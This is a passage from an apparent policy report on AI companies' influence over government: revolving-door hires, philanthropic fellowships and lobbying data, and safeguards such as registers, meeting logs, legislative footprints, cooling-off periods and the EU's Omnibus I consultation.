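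Sacks, a venture capitalist, combined these methods. He and his firm sold some holdings, and in 2025 the White House gave him waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI while keeping other holdings. That November, the *New York Times* reported that he still had stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

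The waivers make his case easier to study than Clifford's because they contain an official description of the conflict and the government's reasons for accepting it. A researcher could use them with his financial disclosures to test whether decisions he worked on helped companies in his portfolio more than similar companies outside it. A general rise in AI share prices would not be enough to show that his investments influenced his advice, because an adviser with no investments might have given the same advice.

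Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to the government, create a similar overlap. Shone (2026) reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that two institutes and Faculty had placed people in Britain's technology department. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme and then lent them back to do their old job. Rules on lobbying by former officials are poorly suited to someone who does the same government work for an outside employer.

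### Rules on leaving office

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former ministers and senior officials to seek advice before taking outside jobs, usually for two years after leaving office. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) could attach conditions but had no power to punish anyone who ignored them. Its former chair Eric Pickles called it "next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*).

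ACOBA closed in October 2025, and the prime minister's ethics adviser now handles former ministers' cases. ACOBA's other main successor, the Civil Service Commission (2025), handles only the cases of the most senior civil servants and special advisers. Departments handle most others themselves.

Ministers who seriously breach the rules must now expect to repay their severance pay, according to Thomas-Symonds (2025). However, the new bodies do not control the rules, which "belong to the government", as the head of the Commission put it in *Advising on exits* (Stuart, 2025). *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reported that ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, wanted simpler and stronger rules and warned that restructuring alone was not enough.

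Clifford's move shows another limit of the British system. Officials assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. That code is designed to manage conflicts while someone holds a public post, whereas the Business Appointment Rules cover jobs taken afterwards.

US law generally lets former officials work for any employer but restricts what they can do for it. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract, case or investigation that they handled personally. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and the most senior may not lobby top officials across the executive branch for two years.

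The lifetime ban does not cover broad policy, so it would not stop someone who drafted the AI Action Plan from lobbying on it later. Former officials can also usually advise an employer behind the scenes. As a candidate, Donald Trump promised to ban federal workers from joining companies they had regulated. Headley (2026) reports in *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse* that Trump has not done so as president and has let some existing restrictions lapse.

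In the EU, Commission staff must report any job they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid it or set conditions. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they worked on. Former commissioners may not lobby on their old portfolios for two years, and former MEPs may not lobby the Parliament for six months. National ministers follow national rules, so none of these limits applied when France's former digital minister Cédric O became Mistral's main lobbyist.

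### Why governments hire from developers

Most people who have trained and tested the largest models have worked for the few companies that build them, so governments that want this expertise in-house often hire from those companies. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI, where Irving had also worked earlier. Without such recruits, the institute would depend more on what companies chose to tell it.

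Former employees may still trust their old colleagues too readily, or own shares in their old company. The institute tests models from several developers, so researchers who knew who worked on each test could check whether staff find fewer faults in their former employer's models than other testers do. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became the institute's first chair in 2023, he agreed to limits on the investments he could hold.

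The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, involves staff moves in both directions between government and industry. The government planned to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia could nominate their own employees. According to Fortune (2026), participants can apply for full-time jobs at these companies after two years, and the companies have promised to consider them.

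The Tech Force programme could give agencies skills they badly lack. But its participants will know from the start which companies may hire them next, and some of those companies also sell AI to the government. If this biases purchasing decisions, partner companies would probably win more contracts from teams with Tech Force members than from similar teams without them.

Salla ran Meta's lobbying in Brussels from 2020 to 2023 and became an MEP in 2024. Her votes aren't enough to tell Meta's influence from her own politics, because many in her centre-right group also favour lighter digital rules. A better test would be her position on issues where Meta and her group disagree. MEPs must declare their recent jobs, so voters and colleagues at least know which possible conflicts of interest to look for.

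### Fellowships paid for by philanthropists

Non-profits, as well as AI companies, help to staff governments. In the United States, the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which regards catastrophic risks from AI as a priority. Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

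*Politico* reported on the network in 2023. Critics argued that the fellows drew Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that strict licensing of advanced models could help the leading developers. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows which policies to support. Its defenders could add that congressional offices choose their own fellows and have few staff who understand the technology.

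*Politico* found later that year that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a long-established scientific society.

Whoever pays, a fellow brings expertise but may share the funder's outlook and may hope for a later job at an organisation the funder supports. Safety-minded philanthropists often want stricter rules than developers do, so their fellows could shift policy in the opposite direction. Researchers could measure that shift by comparing offices that received a fellow with offices that applied for one and did not get one. Comparing all offices with and without fellows would exaggerate the effect, because a senator who already worried about AI would be more likely to ask for a safety-minded fellow.

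### Counting the moves

No known dataset covers everyone who has moved between government and AI companies in the US, the UK and the EU. The closest is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project. The group searched for senior Biden administration officials who had gone to AI companies, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. By August 2026 it had found more than 100.

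The tracker defines the industry broadly, including chipmakers, defence companies, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms with prominent stakes in AI start-ups, and it counts board members as well as employees. The number working for frontier developers is therefore smaller than the headline total. But targeted searches will miss people with sparse public profiles.

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) argues that these hires help companies obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts. It also suggests that companies are preparing for a future Democratic administration in which these people could return to power. The timing fits the second claim, since the officials' party had lost the White House. But the group acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who wanted to stay. Some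 of them may have joined AI companies just because they needed a job and the industry was growing.

A total of 100 moves is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have moved. A US president fills about 4,000 political posts, so 100 moves would be 2.5 percent of one full set of appointees. The true share could be lower, because many posts had more than one holder during Biden's term and the tracker also covers career officials. It could be higher if the searches missed many people. Even an exact share would need a comparison, such as the share who joined banks or law firms, or the share of an earlier administration's officials who joined technology companies.

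Among lobbyists at lobbying firms in the sample that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used, 41.6 percent had held federal political or government jobs. If the same share applied to the 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, nearly 1,500 of them would be former officials or staff. That would be a large number, but it would not show that AI lobbyists were more likely than other lobbyists to have worked in government.

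A list of prominent cases can't support a comparison of this kind, because journalists and campaigners notice a former prime minister who joins Anthropic but rarely notice one who joins an insurer. The list also omits officials who turned down developers' offers and those who were strict with a company that hired them anyway. ACOBA published its advice only once someone had taken up or announced a job, so its public letters also leave out jobs that former ministers asked about but didn't pursue.

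A better dataset would start with everyone in a defined group, such as all senior officials in Britain's technology department on a given date, and follow them for several years. Researchers could then check whether those who joined AI companies had made different decisions in government from those who did not.

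## Safeguards against capture

No known study has measured whether any safeguard reduces AI companies' influence over policy. The evidence comes from other industries, from research on lobbying in general and, in one case, from a laboratory experiment. Reformers mostly recommend the same eight measures, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support |
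|---|---|---|
| Registers covering in-house staff and spending by issue | Companies lobby unseen or report one sum for everything | Evidence that it helps research; some evidence that people leave registers |
| Prompt meeting logs that state positions | Entries appear late and give vague purposes | Evidence that it helps research; argument that it restrains lobbying |
| Published record of whose input changed a law | Outsiders can't trace a change to its source | Argument |
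| Balance rules for closed consultations | Officials hear mostly from business | Evidence of the problem; argument for the remedy |
| Public declarations of advisers' interests | Conflicts of interest stay hidden | Experimental evidence that disclosure alone can backfire |
| Enforced cooling-off periods | Former officials sell their contacts | Evidence that officials respond; none on total influence |
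| Technical expertise inside government | Officials depend on companies for information | Indirect evidence from US states |
| Funding for groups without commercial interests | Affected groups can't afford to take part | Argument; studies of lobbying resources suggest modest effects |

### Lobbying registers

Britain's register leaves out companies' own lobbyists, and US reports give one sum for all issues. Other governments already collect the missing information.

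In Ireland, a company with more than ten employees must report three times a year on lobbying by its own staff. It must name the ministers, special advisers or senior officials it contacted, and state the subject and the result it wanted. These reports could help explain Ireland's position on AI training data during its Council presidency.

Two US states require disclosures that could fill gaps in federal lobbying reports. In Wisconsin, organisations must estimate how much of their lobbying time they spent on each major bill or topic. Such an estimate for OpenAI's $890,000 would be rough, but much better than dividing the sum by the number of issue codes. In Colorado, lobbyists must disclose whether they support, oppose or want to amend a bill, so researchers can check who took which side on the state's AI discrimination law.

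Registers have also become more common in Europe. In 2015, only seven of 19 EU countries surveyed regulated lobbying, according to EUobserver's *Toughen rules on lobbying or risk corruption, watchdog warns EU*. Transparency International EU's *Lobby transparency in the EU* (2026) counts 15 member states with public registers, though their scope and quality vary considerably.

There is good evidence that detailed registers help outsiders study influence. Since 2024, Germany has required lobbyists to upload their main position papers, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used papers from the German register to compare the Digital Omnibus with companies' requests. But the Commission still proposed much of what those companies wanted, so disclosure did not obviously weaken their lobbying.

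Stricter rules can also lead people to stop registering as lobbyists. The number of registered US lobbyists fell after Congress tightened the law in 2007 and President Obama restricted lobbyists' access to government jobs in 2009. The Center for Responsive Politics, a research group, found that 46 percent of people who reported lobbying in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some had probably stopped lobbying, while others may have kept their activity below the reporting threshold. The political scientists Herschel Thomas and Timothy LaPira estimated in 2017 that there were about as many unregistered people working to influence federal policy as registered lobbyists.

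A register therefore needs a broad definition of lobbying and must give lobbyists a reason to sign up. The European Commission did the latter in December 2014, when it stopped commissioners and their closest advisers from meeting unregistered lobbyists, according to Transparency International EU's *New EU lobbying rules are timid and cosmetic*. Such a ban gives large companies a stronger reason to register than a small fine, which they might ignore, because they rely heavily on such meetings.

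The main drawback is paperwork, which burdens small groups most. Scotland exempts most organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff. An exemption based only on size would also cover a trade association with three employees and very rich members, so Ireland requires representative bodies with even one employee to report.

### Meeting logs and legislative footprints

The EU already publishes records of many meetings within two weeks. These logs would be even more useful if officials recorded what each organisation had asked for. The entry for Microsoft's meeting with Liz Kendall about the "UK Tech landscape" would then show whether the company had raised copyright, and researchers could compare its request with later policy.

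Most of the experts Wei and colleagues spoke to were pessimistic about relying on transparency alone, and one said that requiring disclosure of lobbyists' meetings would be slightly but not very effective. Another disagreed, citing the Lobbying Disclosure Act as an example of strictly enforced transparency. The slow follow-up on missing US reports makes that example less convincing.

Officials often object that publicity makes people less candid. A company might not describe a dangerous flaw in its model if a summary would appear online two weeks later. Governments can address this by delaying or withholding security details while still publishing the policy request. The best British evidence comes from freedom of information law, which raised similar fears. Robert Hazell and colleagues at University College London interviewed officials and found little sign that the law had stopped them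 giving frank advice or keeping records. Their study concerned officials, and companies might react differently.

A legislative footprint goes further by recording whose input changed a law. Transparency International called for one in 2015. Since 2024, German ministries have had to disclose when lobbying substantially affected a draft bill, and the European Parliament requires MEPs leading work on a law to list the organisations that gave them input. Such a list is less useful than a record of what changed. For the Council's 2022 decision to soften its position on general-purpose AI, a full footprint would show the old text, the new text, who asked for the change and why officials agreed.

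The case for footprints rests on argument rather than evidence. Officials would write the record, and they could credit a small charity and omit a phone call from a large company. Alexander Love's study of US rules found that agencies often cited comments without changing anything, so a footprint could also credit input that had no effect. Publishing the original requests alongside the officials' explanation would at least let others check their account.

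### The sustainability omnibus

Closed consultations let officials move fast and choose whom they hear. In early 2025 the European Commission wanted to cut back two laws, one on companies' sustainability reporting and the other on environmental damage and human rights abuses in their supply chains. It held no public consultation on the package, called Omnibus I, and prepared no impact assessment. It invited 110 organisations to a closed roundtable on 6 February and presented its proposal 20 days later.

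For *By invitation only*, a report for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) obtained the guest list, analysed the published meetings of the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, and of the Parliament's lead negotiator, Jörgen Warborn, and compared corporate lobbying positions with the final law.

Of the 110 organisations at the roundtable, at least two-thirds represented business interests, 13 called themselves NGOs, and 12 were not in the Transparency Register. They were a tiny fraction of all registered organisations but accounted for more than a tenth of the Commission's published lobby meetings since December 2024. The roundtable therefore mostly gave more access to organisations that already had it.

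The Commission justified the package partly as relief for small businesses. Yet small businesses and their representatives accounted for fewer than 4 percent of the meetings that Dombrovskis, his cabinet and Warborn held. The final law, adopted in February 2026, exempted many more companies and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Kergueno and colleagues consider this outcome close to what a narrow group of companies had demanded.

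They also found a rare claim of influence by a company. ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later said the supply-chain law had been "modified because of our advocacy". This is better evidence than matching text, but companies like to take credit, as Anthropic did with the US AI Action Plan. The Commission's president had already announced the omnibus in November 2024, so the roundtable cannot explain the decision to cut the laws, though it could have affected how deeply the Commission cut them.

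The method would suit the Digital Omnibus well because company papers, meeting logs and successive texts exist. Dated internal drafts would strengthen it further.

The Commission did not publish the roundtable's guest list, relying on an exemption for meetings that it requests to gather facts or expertise. Transparency International EU requested the list on 10 February 2026, a year after the roundtable (Artibani, 2026), and received it about five months later, 17 months after the event.

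Omnibus I was not the only such case. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* reports that business made up 71.1 percent of participants in the "implementation dialogues" that commissioners hold, and civil society 11.3 percent. Seven of 22 "reality checks", which are closed meetings with people who apply EU rules in practice, included only businesses.

### The finding of maladministration

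Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman about Omnibus I and two other sets of proposals, on migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission replied that its Better Regulation rules, which normally require impact assessments and public consultations, were not legally binding and allowed exceptions in urgent cases.

In her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (November 2025), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found several failings that together amounted to maladministration. The rules did not define urgency, so the Commission's leaders could call almost anything urgent. For Omnibus I, the only record of the decision to skip an impact assessment was an email that gave no reason. Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the proposal. Anjinho also found that the Commission had not sought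 balanced views on Omnibus I or a farming proposal.

The finding concerns procedure. Anjinho did not decide whether companies had influenced the proposals or whether the evidence behind them was sound.

The European Commission set out its new approach in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), an April policy paper. It will judge urgency by looking at crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and any "political context creating a need for urgent action". It promises to record and explain exemptions, and to produce impact assessments for more proposals. In urgent cases it will normally publish a call for evidence, which anyone can answer.

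That last promise could make a difference. The Commission's call for evidence on these reforms drew 288 responses, 42 percent from companies and business associations and 23 percent from NGOs. At the Omnibus I roundtable, the shares were at least 67 percent and 12 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two exercises covered different subjects and people chose whether to answer the call, but an open call does let uninvited groups respond.

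The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) closed the cases in June. Anjinho welcomed the Commission's reply but still had doubts. She pointed out that a call for evidence comes before people can see which option the Commission prefers, and she thought "political context" was too vague. She also noted that the promised records seem to cover exemptions requested by departments but not those ordered from above, as they were in the three cases she had examined.

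In the most urgent cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive an impact assessment, consultation and review by the Commission's quality-control board (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The complainants pointed out that nobody else makes this decision when that commissioner is also in charge of the proposal. The Commission may publish its supporting analysis up to three months after a proposal, but the Parliament and the Council adopted the farming law in two months. Kergueno and colleagues object that closed consultations still have no requirements for balance, registration or transparency.

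Criticism has come from official bodies as well as campaigners. Sweden's Better Regulation Council, Regelrådet (2026), summarised a study of how seven countries handled the omnibus proposals. Only one country had made a preliminary national impact assessment, and the study recommended that the EU always carry out proportionate assessments itself. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, supported simpler rules but also called for clearer safeguards in *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

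The Commission was still revising its detailed guidelines in October, and by early December it had a new Better Regulation handbook. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that had helped bring the complaint about Omnibus I, said the handbook weakens scrutiny and sidelines independent expertise (quoted in Penfrat, 2026). Anjinho plans to judge the new rules by how the Commission applies them.

A narrow consultation is sometimes defensible. During the farmers' protests of 2024, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations because they knew which rules caused problems in practice. A strict quota might have slowed the response or filled seats with people who had little to add. Publishing the guest list and minutes would take far less time and would let excluded groups object before the law was final, though this too is untested.

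### Declarations of interests

Public declarations of interests let outsiders look for decisions that helped an adviser's own investments. In Britain, Matt Clifford's published declaration was too brief to allow this.

Disclosure alone may not improve the advice. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. The effect may be weaker in politics, because government advisers have reputations to protect and journalists and rivals can read their declarations. But the experiment is a good reason to combine declarations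 with recusal or the sale of shares.

Declarations also need to be reviewed by people who can judge them. An academic told Wei and colleagues that US government reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous for AI and technology than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know the companies or the jobs well enough. Training the offices' staff would be fairly cheap.

Some conflicts of interest are public from the start. Warborn led the Parliament's work on Omnibus I while he was president of SME Europe, a registered lobby group for small businesses. The register entry made his two roles easy to find but did not stop him from holding both. Ten organisations filed a conflict-of-interest complaint with the Parliament's ethics advisers in December 2025 (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025, *Ten civil society organisations submit conflict-of-interest complaint on leading Omnibus MEP*).

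Full declarations of interests can deter recruits who value their privacy or who have promised investors confidentiality. A government could deter fewer of them by requiring full disclosure only from advisers who work on broad strategy, whose conflicts are hardest to manage by stepping aside.

### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods change what former officials do. Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman studied congressional staff before and after the 2007 reforms, which tightened the limits on lobbying by senior staff. Afterwards, a smaller share of the staff covered by the rules became registered lobbyists. The study could not show how many gave unregistered advice instead, so the total effect on influence is unknown.

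Officials also seem to adjust their careers to avoid the rules. Some US restrictions apply only to officials paid above a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao, found an unusual number of salaries just below it in federal payroll records. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent contact with high-paying industries, the paper estimated that about a third of regulators gave up some pay to stay under the threshold. These regulators produced fewer and less costly rules. That fits the theory that officials go easy on future employers, though people who avoid promotion may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

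The payroll study supports both sides of the argument. If officials accept lower pay to keep their options open, the restrictions matter to them, and stricter ones could deter some people from joining and others from taking senior posts. This would be a serious problem for a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which competes with developers for a small number of researchers.

Exceptions to lobbying bans can also leave former officials with most of their influence. Canada bars former senior officials from lobbying for five years, but lets them work for a company that lobbies as long as lobbying is not a significant part of their own job. They can therefore advise the company's lobbyists on whom to approach.

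A rule against lobbying and behind-the-scenes advice would do less harm to recruitment than a ban on working for developers. A former model tester could take a research job at a developer but could not help its policy team. Longer restrictions also make some sense for senior people, because work by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggests that contacts lose value as former colleagues leave office. No study has tested a particular length of ban on AI officials. Enforcement is a more obvious place to start, since Britain's old committee could not punish anyone who ignored its conditions.

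### Expertise inside government

Officials who understand AI can check what companies tell them. The best evidence that such expertise makes officials less dependent on companies comes from US state legislatures. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied bills drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings conservative legislators together with businesses, and found that states were more likely to copy the bills when their legislators had less time, staff and experience. His finding concerns general capacity rather than knowledge of AI, but it probably applies to AI policy too, because legislators without help have more need of a ready-made text.

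Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in both government and civil society, including full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Expertise won't always lead to stricter rules, as a former congressional staffer told them that offices with more technical staff were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This was an improvement if those rules were unworkable, but it could also have been industry influence if companies had paid for the staff.

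The main costs are salaries and computing power. Governments that can't match developers' pay will depend on people who expect to return to industry, so this safeguard works better alongside limits on lobbying after they leave government. Of the eight measures, it is the most likely to be worth its cost even if companies have little influence, because officials need to understand AI models to regulate them.

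### Funding for groups without commercial interests

Small charities often can't pay someone to attend months of technical meetings. The EU already funds four organisations to take part in standards work. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors, which might otherwise rely on money from the companies they study.

More money may not change many outcomes, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources had little bearing on lobbying success. Money probably matters more in technical work that few people follow, such as writing standards, where a group has no say without an expert who attends regularly. This inference is based on how standards committees operate, and nobody has measured the effect.

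Funding also creates dependence. In 2025, centre-right MEPs attacked EU grants to environmental groups, claiming that the Commission had paid them to lobby for its own policies. The Commission had already told recipients not to use the money to lobby the EU institutions. Philanthropists have preferences too, as the dispute over Horizon's fellows showed. Fixed, multi-year grants from a body that does not make AI policy would reduce this dependence, though politicians would still set the body's budget.

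Wei and colleagues note that wider participation can slow policymaking. Even so, one expert they interviewed thought that access mattered most before officials draft a proposal, because the initial framing is hard to change later.

### Reform proposals in Britain and the United States

Britain has discussed many of these changes for years and made few of them. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended monthly publication of ministers' meetings, better descriptions of those meetings, entries for special advisers and a single searchable database. Departments still publish the main returns quarterly.

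Campaigners have used examples from other industries to press for change. *Fossil fuel giants successfully lobbied on aviation fuel, oil and gas licences* (Shone, 2025) covered a report that oil and gas companies had weakened or altered Conservative policies without scrutiny. The fuller register entries proposed by Spotlight on Corruption would make such claims much easier to test, and would help most with AI if the register also covered developers' own staff.

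In the United States, senators have repeatedly introduced a Close the Revolving Door Act, which would permanently ban former members of Congress from lobbying, but none of the versions introduced up to 2025 became law. Meanwhile, the executive branch has let some existing restrictions lapse. Any bill still pending will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it under Democratic control.

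Campaign Legal Center concentrates on elections and wants fuller disclosure of political donors and stronger enforcement of the rule that outside groups must act independently of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, which would require the Supreme Court to reverse its earlier rulings or the states to ratify a constitutional amendment. These reforms would reveal or limit money that lobbying reports omit, but they would not make companies disclose what they ask officials to do.
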